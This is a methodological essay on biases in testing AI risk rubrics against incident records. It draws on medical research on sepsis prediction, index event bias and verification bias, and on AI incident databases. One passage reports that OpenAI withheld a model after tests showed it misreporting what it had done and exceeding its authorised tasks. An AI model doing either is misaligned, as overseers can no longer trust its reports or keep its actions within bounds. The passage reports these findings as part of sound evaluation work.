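A blind rater can still be misled by documents that exist only because someone had begun to suspect trouble. This is easy to study in hospital records, because software logs the time of every order. The Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals use, recalculates every 20 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

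They took each patient's highest score, first from the whole stay and then only from the time before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Finally, they also excluded scores recorded after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders could mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
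|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, flagged patients developed sepsis about as often as patients in general, so the flag carried no information. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model performed worse without them partly because it uses antibiotics as a predictor. If so, its scores would have reflected what doctors already suspected.

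A test that runs until the formal onset of sepsis therefore ends too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read vignettes from eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model could first warn of sepsis hours after a doctor would have started antibiotics and still be counted as having predicted it.

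The exact AUCs need some caution because patients had different lengths of time to reach a high score. Those with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, which would inflate the 0.87. But the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it after a median of only 5 hours. If the other patients' scores ran until discharge, those patients had far more chances to reach a high score in the second row, and perhaps in the third. This could help explain how an AUC fell below 0.50. Epic disputes the wider conclusion. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with different workflows had published evidence that the model improved patient outcomes.

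For an AI system, complaints, emergency patches and outside reviews correspond to the blood culture. If a rubric gives points for known safety problems, a system already in trouble will score higher because people have started to look. Investigators add more facts after the incident, and auditors sometimes have to reconstruct even the system's purpose from the incident report. An auditor can prevent both problems by using only documents dated on or before the launch. A cut-off on the day before the incident would exclude the investigation but keep the complaints.

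Scoring earlier can lower accuracy even when a model uses no doctors' orders. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 with scores taken before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 with scores taken before the first order. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that orders mattered, but part of that drop probably came from having less data early in a stay.

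### Counting back from the event

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, explain how the timing of measurements can make a predictor look more accurate than it is. People who will have a heart attack at first resemble everyone else, then gradually diverge. A study that measures them at the time of the attack, or at a fixed interval before it, observes them when the difference is large. A doctor sees patients at every stage and can't pick out those who are six months from an attack, because the attack hasn't happened yet.

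Suppose a blood marker rises steadily over ten years to 10 points above normal at the time of the attack. Investigators who measure it in hospital will find a difference of 10 points, but doctors who measure it at random moments during those years will find an average difference of 5. Yuan and colleagues call this error temporal bias. It comes from when investigators observe people, so it can occur even if they chose the right people. It can't affect a predictor that never changes, such as a gene variant.

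Yuan and colleagues' first demonstration uses lipoprotein(a), a blood protein that a large international study had measured in patients arriving at hospital with a heart attack. They simulated paths its level might have followed as it rose before the heart attack, then recalculated its association with heart attacks using the level at random moments along those paths. When the level rose gradually, the association was between 17% and 64% of the published size. It stayed close to the published size only when the level jumped at the very start of the path and then remained constant.

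These percentages depend on the assumption that lipoprotein(a) rises before an attack. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to prove that a forward-looking study would have found a weaker association. They did find that a person's levels vary. In 7,128 patients with repeated tests, choosing each heart attack patient's lower or higher readings changed the association to between 52% and 137% of what a random reading would have given. This is good evidence that the timing of a test can matter for this protein, but not that levels rise before an attack.

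The second demonstration uses insurance claims to predict childbirth, which follows a familiar course. Yuan and colleagues took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 women of similar age and postcode who did not give birth that year. They trained models on one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. By then the future mothers were about six months pregnant, and their claims contained many signs of it. The models did well when tested on claims from the same point in pregnancy.

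Yuan and colleagues then applied the same models to every woman's claims from January to predict who would give birth that year, and performance fell sharply. Many of the women who would give birth late in the year were not yet pregnant, and the models classified them as non-cases with high confidence. Models trained on January claims performed at an intermediate level, and their predictions for late births were appropriately uncertain. A neural network did better than logistic regression on the first test but worse on the January claims, so using a more powerful method didn't fix the problem.

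Childbirth is an extreme example, as Yuan and colleagues say, because pregnancy begins abruptly. Their third example is subtler. A Spanish study with questions about the past year had found fewer heart attacks among people who ate the most olive oil, while an Italian study with questions about the past two years had not. Yuan and colleagues simulated both approaches with records from the Nurses' Health Study, which included 3,188 women with heart attacks. They found the protective association when they looked back one year, but only 41% of the simulated studies found a significant result when they looked back two years. They call the association an artefact of method, which seems too strong, since a real short-term effect could also fade over a longer period. But the simulation shows that two studies can disagree just because they look back over different periods.

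The same error could make a useless AI rubric look impressive. Suppose the rubric flags any deployment with more than a million users, and popularity is unrelated to harm. Among both cases and non-cases, 10% have that many users at launch and 60% do eighteen months later. An auditor takes user numbers for the cases from news reports of incidents about eighteen months after launch. For the non-cases, the auditor uses launch announcements. The rubric will appear to have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, for a diagnostic odds ratio of 13.5. Scoring both groups at launch gives the correct odds ratio of 1.

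Scoring both groups at eighteen months would also make the comparison fair and give an odds ratio of 1, but nobody could have had that score when deciding whether to launch.

Yuan and colleagues suggest several remedies for medical studies. Investigators can look back from each event by a random interval, if the intervals reach far enough to cover the whole progression from health to illness. They can take several windows from each person's history. They can start everyone at a date that doctors could identify at the time, such as a birthday. The last option is the simplest for a pre-deployment rubric, because every system has a launch date whether or not it later fails.

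### Language models as raters

An auditor with thousands of deployments to score may prompt a language model to rate each system as of its launch. If the later failure was in the model's training data, the model may be no better at ignoring it than Fischhoff's students were. Removing the incident from the documents won't remove what the model learned about it in training.

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from backtests of forecasting, in which researchers ask a model about past events as if they had not yet happened. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the model's stated reasons into claims and checks whether each was knowable by the forecast date. Models used a substantial amount of later information with both ordinary prompting and unfiltered search. The paper's own system, TimeSPEC, reduced leakage while keeping accuracy, but only when it used both of its mechanisms,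 which involve search and supervision. On tasks about share prices, basketball salaries and legal cases, enforcing the date strictly reduced accuracy more where the task relied more on later information, so some of the original accuracy had come from that information.

Checking a model's stated reasons can't detect a memory that raises a rating without appearing in the explanation. Another approach is to compare the model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that a model usually has fresher background knowledge about events before its cutoff, so it can do better on them without having memorised any outcome. The paper examined five models that had looked suspicious on this comparison and found no significant leakage at the cutoffs it tested.

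These results are compatible because one paper looked for later information in a model's reasons and the other looked for an unfair gain in its scores. An auditor can't learn from either paper how much a model remembers about notorious AI failures. Such failures probably appear in training data more often than the answer to a typical forecasting question, so finding no significant leakage in five models gives limited reassurance.

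The most direct safeguard is to use a model whose training data ends before the incident. This is feasible for recent incidents, but for older ones the auditor would have to use an outdated model. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* describes the same difficulty with building a clean reference model, since its training cutoff would have to come before every question in the test.

Such a model also needs documents from the right period, and a search engine's date filter isn't enough to ensure this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search restricted to dates before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One result had the wrong date and described later events. Another explained how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened that day. A fixed set of archived documents that the auditor has checked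 by hand avoids the problem of wrong dates, but the choice of documents can still hint at the outcome.

The choice of question can also hint at the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that researchers often write backtest questions from later news reports. Reporters write less about a company after it shuts down, so a question about a company's results the following year suggests that it survived. A request to score an obscure scheduling tool could likewise suggest that something went wrong with it, unless the auditor also asks about many obscure tools that did no harm.

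### Hindsight in the rubric itself

Blind raters, documents frozen at launch and a common scoring date help protect the rating from hindsight, but people may have written the rubric with the same incidents in mind. After a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, "offers health information" looks like an obvious criterion, just as students who knew that the British had won thought learning caution was important. The chatbot will score high on a rubric with that criterion even if the rater has never heard of it and reads only documents from before its launch.

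The remedy is to test the rubric only on incidents that happened after its criteria, weights and threshold were fixed. That may leave very few incidents, and the auditor still needs launch documents that nobody had a reason to save. Developers and journalists may since have archived everything about the systems that failed and nothing about the harmless ones. If so, excluding systems with missing documents would remove mostly non-cases, while scoring them on whatever survives would mean comparing full records with thin ones. Scoring every new deployment at launch and storing the scores avoids this problem, but the auditor then has to wait for the outcomes.

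## Cohorts already filtered by an earlier event, by checking or by intervention

Even when assessors store every score at launch, an auditor can still test the scores on an unrepresentative set of systems. The auditor may study only deployments that have already had one incident. Inspectors may have looked for faults mainly where the score was high, or a company may have cancelled the launches that worried it most. These filters act before the auditor has any data, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction.

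### People who have already had the event

Some well-known risk factors seem to stop mattering, or even become protective, after a person's first event. *Index event bias* (Dahabreh and Kent, 2011) lists several such paradoxes. Thrombophilias, conditions that make blood clot too easily, raise the risk of a first clot in a deep vein but not of a second. Aspirin users have a lower risk of cardiac events but a higher risk of recurrence. Obesity is a risk factor for coronary artery disease, yet among patients who already have the disease, obese people seem to live longer.

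The proposed explanation is index event bias. A study of recurrence includes only people who had the first event, and this selection can create a link between causes that are unrelated in the whole population.

Suppose 100,000 AI deployments launch. Half have wide reach and half run without human supervision, and the two traits are unrelated. Each trait adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk of a first incident. Reach has no effect on the risk of a second incident, which is 10% for supervised deployments and 40% for unsupervised ones.

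| Reach | Supervision | Deployments | First incidents | Second incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | 25,000 | 50 (0.2%) | 5 (10%) |
| Narrow | No | 25,000 | 250 (1.0%) | 100 (40%) |
| Wide | Yes | 25,000 | 250 (1.0%) | 25 (10%) |
| Wide | No | 25,000 | 450 (1.8%) | 180 (40%) |

Deployments with wide reach have a first incident 2.3 times as often as the rest (1.4% against 0.6%). Among deployments that have had one, however, wide reach looks protective, since 29% of the wide-reach deployments have a second incident, compared with 35% of the others. Narrow-reach deployments must have failed for some other reason, and 83% of their failures were unsupervised, compared with 64% of the wide-reach failures. Even if wide reach truly raised the risk of a second incident by a fifth, the two groups would have the same rate of second incidents.

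The result depends on how the causes combine. If each trait multiplied the risk of a first incident by five, unsupervised deployments with wide reach would have a risk of 5% instead of 1.8%. Then 83% of failures would be unsupervised whatever their reach, and the bias would disappear.

The figures of 29% and 35% are correct predictions for deployments that have already failed once, but it would be a mistake to apply them to new launches or to conclude that wide reach protects a system. A rubric that flagged only wide reach would have an AUC of 0.60 for first incidents and 0.47 for second ones, so testing it on repeat failures would make a modestly useful criterion look worse than chance.

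### Whether selection explains the real paradoxes

Choi, Nguyen and colleagues, writing about rheumatic disease, suggest that index event bias may be a common reason for such findings. Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, doubt that the bias is strong enough to explain them. They modelled a population in which obesity and a second, unmeasured trait both cause diabetes, and looked only at the people with diabetes. They gave obesity a harmful effect that multiplied the odds of death by 2.7. Obesity appeared protective only at extreme settings, such as odds ratios of about 20 for each of the three links that create the bias (obesity to diabetes, the other trait to diabetes, and the other trait to death). Researchers would be unlikely to overlook a trait that powerful. Sperrin and colleagues also note that general-population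 studies have found a similar protective association, which selection by disease cannot explain.

Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, give a formula for the largest bias that selection could cause. If the unmeasured trait multiplies the risk of entering the study by *a* and the risk of the outcome by *b*, for exposed and unexposed people alike, the observed risk ratio can differ from the true one by at most a factor of

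$$\left(\frac{ab}{a+b-1}\right)^2$$

The upper limit on the bias is 1.8 when *a* and *b* are both 2, and 5.2 when both are 4. If either is 1, there is no bias. The actual error may be far smaller than these limits. Banack and colleagues conclude that the bias may be small in many studies but can reverse an effect in some.

*Adjustment for index event bias in genome-wide association studies of subsequent events* reports a small bias in Crohn's disease. In a scarring lung disease, however, a genetic variant that strongly affects who falls ill seemed to create enough bias to reverse its apparent effect on survival.

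A simpler explanation for some paradoxes is that first and second events have different causes. Surgery, for example, can cause a first clot but is over by the time a second might form. *Causes of venous thrombosis* treats this difference between transient and persistent causes as crucial. Variants in the 9p21 region of chromosome 9 raise the risk of coronary heart disease by 15% to 35%, but *Association of Chromosome 9p21 With Subsequent Coronary Heart Disease Events* found no significant association with later events in 103,357 people who already had the disease. Exploratory analyses suggested that selection was unlikely to be the reason. The variants may promote the slow build-up of plaque without making it more likely to rupture.

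Risk factors do not always weaken among people who have already had one event. In *Polygenic Prediction of Recurrent Events After Early-Onset Myocardial Infarction*, a genetic score was better than any single clinical factor at separating patients who had another event from those who didn't. *Obesity as a Risk Factor for Venous Thromboembolism Recurrence* reports that obesity predicted recurrence in every study restricted to people whose first clot had no obvious trigger, although in two of them it did so only among women.

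Sperrin and colleagues argue convincingly that selection doesn't fully explain the obesity paradox. But their argument is mainly about reversed associations, and a risk score can fail a test even if selection only weakens its predictors. An auditor also doesn't need to know whether selection or a change of causes is responsible, because either way accuracy on second incidents is a poor estimate of accuracy on first ones.

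Researchers can look for signs of the selection effect. A gene variant cannot change a person's age, so *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* treats a strong link between variants and age among patients as a warning sign. Among 11,085 people with heart attacks, it found one such link, on chromosome 5. An auditor of AI systems could check whether two criteria are related differently among failed systems than in a random sample of all deployments. In the example above, reach and lack of supervision are unrelated among all deployments but negatively related among failures.

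### Checking mainly the systems that scored high

Many faults are found only if someone looks for them, and people look where they expect to find something. Partial verification bias occurs when investigators confirm the outcome in only some of the people they tested, and the choice of whom to check is related to the test result or other facts about the patient. Sometimes they have no alternative, as with the scans for spread of oesophageal cancer that De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues describe in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. A surgeon can take tissue from the place where a scan shows a bright spot, but if the scan shows nothing, there is no obvious place to take it from.

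Suppose a rubric flags 200 of 1,000 AI systems. Inspectors audit all 200 and find serious faults in 60. They also audit 80 of the 800 unflagged systems and find faults in 4. Among the 280 audited systems, the rubric flagged 60 of the 64 faulty ones, a sensitivity of 94%, but left only 76 of the 216 sound ones unflagged, a specificity of 35%.

Both figures are wrong because the inspectors audited every flagged system but only a tenth of the others. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which uses the fault rate among the audited systems in each group to estimate the number of faults in the whole group:

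| Group | Systems | Audited | Faults found | Estimated faults in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 60 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 80 | 4 (5%) | 40 |

The corrected sensitivity is 60 of 100, or 60%. Of the 900 systems without faults, 760 are unflagged, so the corrected specificity is 84%. In terms of rates, the correction for sensitivity is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.20}{0.30\times0.20+0.05\times0.80}=0.60$$

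The positive predictive value is 30% before and after the correction, because the inspectors audited every flagged system. The diagnostic odds ratio also stays the same, at 8.1, because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel out.

The correction assumes that, among systems with the same rubric result, the decision to audit was in effect random. If inspectors chose the 80 because users had complained about them, the other 720 probably have fewer faults. A fault rate of 1% among those 720 would put the sensitivity at 84%. If inspectors instead chose the 80 with the best documentation, the rest may be worse, and a rate of 10% would put it at 44%. As de Groot and colleagues explain, investigators cannot check the assumption from the data at hand, because the outcomes they would need are the missing ones. Where the reasons for checking are on record, they can use multiple imputation,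 which fills in each missing outcome several times from the outcomes of similar cases. This method still fails if the decision to check depended on something nobody recorded.

The 60% would be imprecise even if the systems had been chosen at random, because it is based on four faults. The 95% interval for the fault rate among unflagged systems runs from about 1.4% to 12%, which corresponds to a sensitivity of roughly 38% to 84%.

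Investigators sometimes check everyone but use a weaker method for people who test negative. In a study of a simple test for elbow fractures, patients who could not fully straighten the arm were to have an X-ray, and the others a follow-up telephone call. However, 181 of the patients with a negative test had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, the estimated probability that a patient with a negative test had no fracture fell below the desired 97%. The same bias would arise if a company inspected its flagged systems and waited for complaints about the rest. If complaints revealed only half of the 40 faults in the unflagged systems above, the rubric's sensitivity would appear to be 75%.

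Routine medical records have this selection problem because doctors use earlier results to decide whom to refer for further tests. Biesheuvel and colleagues call this good clinical practice but a bad starting point for research. A company's inspection log has a similar problem, because the company sensibly sends inspectors to the systems that look most dangerous.

### When people act on the score

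People who act on a risk score may prevent the harm it predicted, and the more they prevent, the less accurate the score appears. Suppose operators add safeguards to all 1,070 deployments that Rubric A flags, 80 of which would otherwise have had incidents. If the safeguards prevent 60 of those incidents, 20 flagged deployments still have incidents, along with the same 20 unflagged ones as before. Rubric A's measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, and its positive predictive value falls from 7.5% to 1.9%. If the safeguards prevent 78 incidents, flagged deployments have incidents no more often than unflagged ones, and the rubric looks useless.

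In such a case, the data accurately measure how often flagged systems fail after operators have responded to the flag, but a launch committee wants to know how often they would fail if nobody responded.

Medicine has the same difficulty with statins, because some people start taking them after a doctor has calculated their risk. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* used English health records from 2004 to 2017 to compare models that accounted for people starting statins later with models that didn't. Those that did generally performed better, but their concordance indices were only slightly higher. A small difference makes sense because statins prevent only some events and only some patients take them. If half the flagged patients took a drug that prevented a quarter of events, events in that group would fall by only an eighth. Withholding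 an AI system from release has a much larger effect, since it prevents every harm that public use could have caused.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies decisions that determine whether an outcome can be observed. For example, a judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing the defendant before trial.

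If a company cancels all 1,070 launches that Rubric A flags, 8,930 deployments remain, of which 20 have incidents. The rubric flagged none of those 20, so its sensitivity in an audit of known incidents would be 0%.

This is verification bias with the groups swapped, because the missing outcomes now belong to the flagged systems. The Begg and Greenes correction would work if the company released some flagged systems at random. Releasing a tenth of them would produce about 8 incidents in 107 deployments, and counting each of those deployments ten times would restore the sensitivity of 80%. But the company would have to release systems it considered dangerous.

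Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a way around this that uses differences between decision-makers. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose outcomes are all known. They then remove those with the highest predicted risk until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compare the failure rate of the remaining defendants with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. The method requires judges who receive similar cases and differ in leniency, so a company with only one launch committee can't use it.

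Acting on a score can also make it look right. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore stop a treatment that would have helped them. More of these patients die, as the model predicted. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients this way and still rank them well once doctors use it. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed what happens to patients. If a model's warnings lead doctors to prevent some deaths, its original predictions should turn out too high.

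### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

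Nobody can observe what the model would have done in public use, so it would be a mistake to count the decision as either a harm avoided or a false alarm. The tests gave direct evidence about the model's behaviour, but only in the situations OpenAI chose. How much harm that behaviour would have caused among millions of users depends on their tasks and the access they would have given the model.

The next model's record can't show whether the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were accurate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. If GPT-6.2 Astra causes no serious incident, the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra may have been too pessimistic, or OpenAI may have fixed the faults they revealed.

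Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models might never reach the public. If companies keep holding back the models with the worst results, the incidents on record will come almost entirely from models that passed. A study of those incidents would then find that pre-release tests had flagged almost none of the models involved, however good the tests were. Companies use some unreleased models internally, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate risk. Incidents there would provide some evidence about models with high risk scores, although employees use a model differently from the public.

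### Which way each filter pushes the result

The table below lists the changes in this section's examples. The first row uses the rubric that flags only wide reach, and the "true" figures in that row are for first incidents.

| Filter | Sensitivity, true → measured | Specificity, true → measured | Positive predictive value, true → measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only systems with an earlier incident | 70% → 66% | 50% → 28% | 1.4% → 29% |
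| Audits mainly of flagged systems | 60% → 94% | 84% → 35% | 30% → 30% |
| Safeguards on flagged systems | 80% → 50% | 90% → 89% | 7.5% → 1.9% |
| No release of flagged systems | 80% → 0% | 90% → 100% | 7.5% → unknown |

The predictive value in the first row rises only because 31% of the systems that fail once fail again, while 1% of all systems fail a first time. Within that group, flagged systems are slightly less likely to fail again than unflagged ones. The direction in this row is the least certain of the four because it depends on how the causes combine and on whether the same causes produce second incidents.

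Selective auditing raises measured sensitivity and lowers measured specificity, while withholding flagged systems does the reverse. A company may well do both, inspecting its flagged systems closely and cancelling or repairing the worst of them. The two errors could then partly offset each other, so a plausible sensitivity of 70% would not show that either error was small. To separate them, an auditor needs to know which systems the inspectors checked, how they chose those systems, and what the company changed or cancelled because of a score.

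## Testing AI risk rubrics on incident databases

Auditors outside a company can rarely see its inspection log or the launches it cancelled, so they usually have to rely on public incident databases, which list AI systems that someone has reported for causing harm. These databases leave out systems that caused no harm and harm that nobody reported. A test based on such a database is therefore a cases-only audit, and its cases are not a random sample of harmful systems.

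### How an incident gets into a database

Before an incident appears in a public database, someone has to notice the harm and realise that an AI system contributed to it. Someone then has to make it public, and a contributor or curator has to find the report and decide that it fits the database's rules. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian leaves witnesses and a police report, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by software may never learn that software was involved.

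The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that draws on media reports, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that it contains too few minor events and too many high-profile ones. They explain that the number of reports depends on three factors, which nobody can separate by looking at the total:

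$$\text{reported incidents}=\text{amount of use}\times\text{incidents per unit of use}\times\text{share reported}$$

A risk rubric rates how dangerous a system is, which can't be inferred from the number of incident reports alone. If reports about chatbots double, the chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested.

### Self-driving cars in California

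Researchers can check the AI Incident Database against better records in California, where every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads must report each collision within ten days and report its total autonomous miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the database's self-driving incidents.

They borrowed a method from public health, where agencies with patchy case counts still try to tell whether a disease is emerging, spreading or settling down. A set of rules assigned each month to one of six phases according to the level and trend of the count. The researchers applied the rules to each source separately, over 85 months. (The paper dates this period from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0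 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097}=0.062$$

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months and the rules put those months in a phase that the state's reports never produced. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. That agreement is still poor, but slightly better than 0.062 suggests. The raw monthly counts, which don't depend on the phases, were also weakly correlated, at 0.12. The correlation rose only to 0.20 when the researchers allowed two months for news to reach the database.

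The two sources also cover different events. The state's reports include collisions of every size in California, while the database includes Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona and crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supervising. The comparison therefore can't show how many Californian collisions the media didn't report, but it does show that the database doesn't reliably indicate how often self-driving cars crash from month to month, even in a field that journalists follow closely.

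The mileage reports give the amount of use, the first factor in the equation. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles drifted downwards. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than worse driving, explains the recorded incidents. The downward drift could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but testing for it required the mileage data. Abraham and colleagues had no measure of use for deepfakes, so they used the number of GitHub users who had starred eight popular tools. They accept that this result describes how reporting changed as tools became available, not the risk per use.

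They also argue that experts can learn more from the database than an algorithm can. By reading its reports, they worked out when Cruise, a robotaxi company, began and stopped driving in California, and those dates matched two of the changes in the state's data. The argument seems plausible, but the match comes from the same paper that analysed the state's data, so it is not a blind test.

### When the route to publication looks like risk

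Some databases contain events that caused no harm, which an auditor might use as non-cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports about AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. It separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible, and records how each event became public. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild or failures with no attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records that came from researchers, as demonstrations or as vulnerabilities they had disclosed to the developer.

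This matters for a criterion that many rubrics include, whether a system can act without a person's approval. The table below covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action:

| Autonomy of the agent | Records | Real harm | Attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
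| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) |

The share with real harm rises from 8% to 54% in the third column, but this is weak support for the criterion because the last column rises in almost the same way. Most records about assistants describe weaknesses that security researchers found before anyone exploited them, while most records about fully autonomous agents describe things that went wrong in use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares with real harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend.

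These adjusted figures are uncertain because some groups contain only one or two records. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but we can't tell from the registry, because its demonstrated weaknesses come from systems that researchers chose to attack, not from harmless deployments.

A few researchers who report many incidents can also change the totals. One security website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records. Overall, 24% of records involved real harm, but the share rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues removed records from the ten largest sources.

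### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a simple risk rubric that sorts uses of AI into tiers. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies these tiers to the incidents in the AI Incident Database. On an undated page, it reports that 3% of incidents would fall in the prohibited tier and 35% in the high-risk tier. Someone could object that the Act misses most of the harm, since the two tiers together account for 38% of incidents.

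As with the heart attack calculators, the 38% means little without the flag rate, which here is the share of all deployments that belong to the two tiers. If that share is f, the incident rate in the two tiers, relative to the rate in all other deployments, is

$$\frac{0.38/f}{0.62/(1-f)}$$

| Share of deployments in the top two tiers | Their incident rate relative to the rest |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6 times |
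| 10% | 5.5 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times |
| 38% | The same |
| 50% | 0.6 times |

We could therefore see the same 38% whether the tiers identify dangerous systems very well or rank them in reverse order. The tracker classifies only incidents, so we can't use it to determine which row applies.

Uneven reporting also biases the figures in the right-hand column. If harm from a system in the top two tiers is twice as likely to reach the database as harm from other systems, each figure should be half as large. With 20% of deployments in those tiers, the true ratio would be 1.2, and a system's tier would be only a very weak indicator of its risk.

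It isn't obvious what to count as a deployment. The most common purpose of the systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos. One free face-swapping program can have thousands of users, and many of the incidents may involve the same program. Counting programs would give a very different value of f than counting users.

The 38% can also change without any change in the tiers. In the tracker, 35% of all incidents are attributed to malicious actors, but 57% of those reported in 2025 are. Most incidents attributed to malicious actors involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. If such incidents fall mainly in the lower tiers, a rise in scams will reduce the top tiers' share, even if hiring software and medical devices are as dangerous as before.

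### Four projects that use known incidents

Other projects use incidents to build or check ratings. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a risk score based on the AI Incident Database. The AIGovOps Foundation publishes a list of well-known failures, each with a control it believes would have helped. Lambros and Wilson (2026) compare an expert ranking of security risks with incident records in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches new AI products with relevant past incidents.

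| Project | What it rates | Incidents | Comparison of harmful and harmless systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | 29 kinds of vulnerability | Over 1,200 | None in its scorecard |
| AIGovOps list | Controls that might have prevented a failure | The failures listed | None |
| OWASP check | 20 kinds of security risk | 6,639 | None |
| RiskLens | How relevant a past incident is to a product | 2,034 | None |

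None of these results shows whether a score given before launch separates systems that later cause harm from systems that don't. The four projects make different claims, however, and the lack of non-cases matters more for some than for others.

#### CORTEX

Muhammad and colleagues sorted incidents into 29 groups, such as leaks of personal data or discriminatory outcomes. Each group receives a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks among the groups, and an impact I for how serious the harm tends to be. A formula turns their product into a number between 0 and 1:

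$$U=1-e^{-kLI}$$

The constant k controls how steeply U rises. The final score is a weighted average of U and five ratings of the setting where the system will operate, such as how exposed it is to the public and how much risk remains after safeguards. U has a weight of 0.35.

The published scorecard rates vulnerabilities in a public chat assistant. In this setting, the five ratings are the same for every vulnerability and add 0.44 to every score, so scores differ only because of likelihood and impact. Toxic or misleading output, with 66 incidents, has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, and scores 0.76. Abuse of feedback loops, with 3 incidents, has the same impact but a likelihood of 0, so it scores 0.44, the lowest possible in this setting. Because the formula multiplies likelihood by impact, a harm that nobody reports would get this minimum score however serious it was.

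Muhammad and colleagues try to allow for uncertainty by recalculating each score 10,000 times with slightly different inputs. They vary likelihood by at most 10% in either direction, which seems far too little for a number based on media reports. In the months that Abraham and colleagues compared, the AI Incident Database never had more than 4 self-driving incidents, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. A likelihood of 0 also stays at 0 in every run, so the groups with the fewest reports appear to have the most certain likelihoods.

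Muhammad and colleagues write that they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624.

The CORTEX paper's outline lists the method, the scorecard with its simulations, and a conclusion, but no test on other incidents or on systems that did no harm. A reader could easily mistake the use of 1,200 incidents to build the score for a test of the score. CORTEX may still be a convenient way for an organisation to record its judgements about risk.

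#### The AIGovOps list

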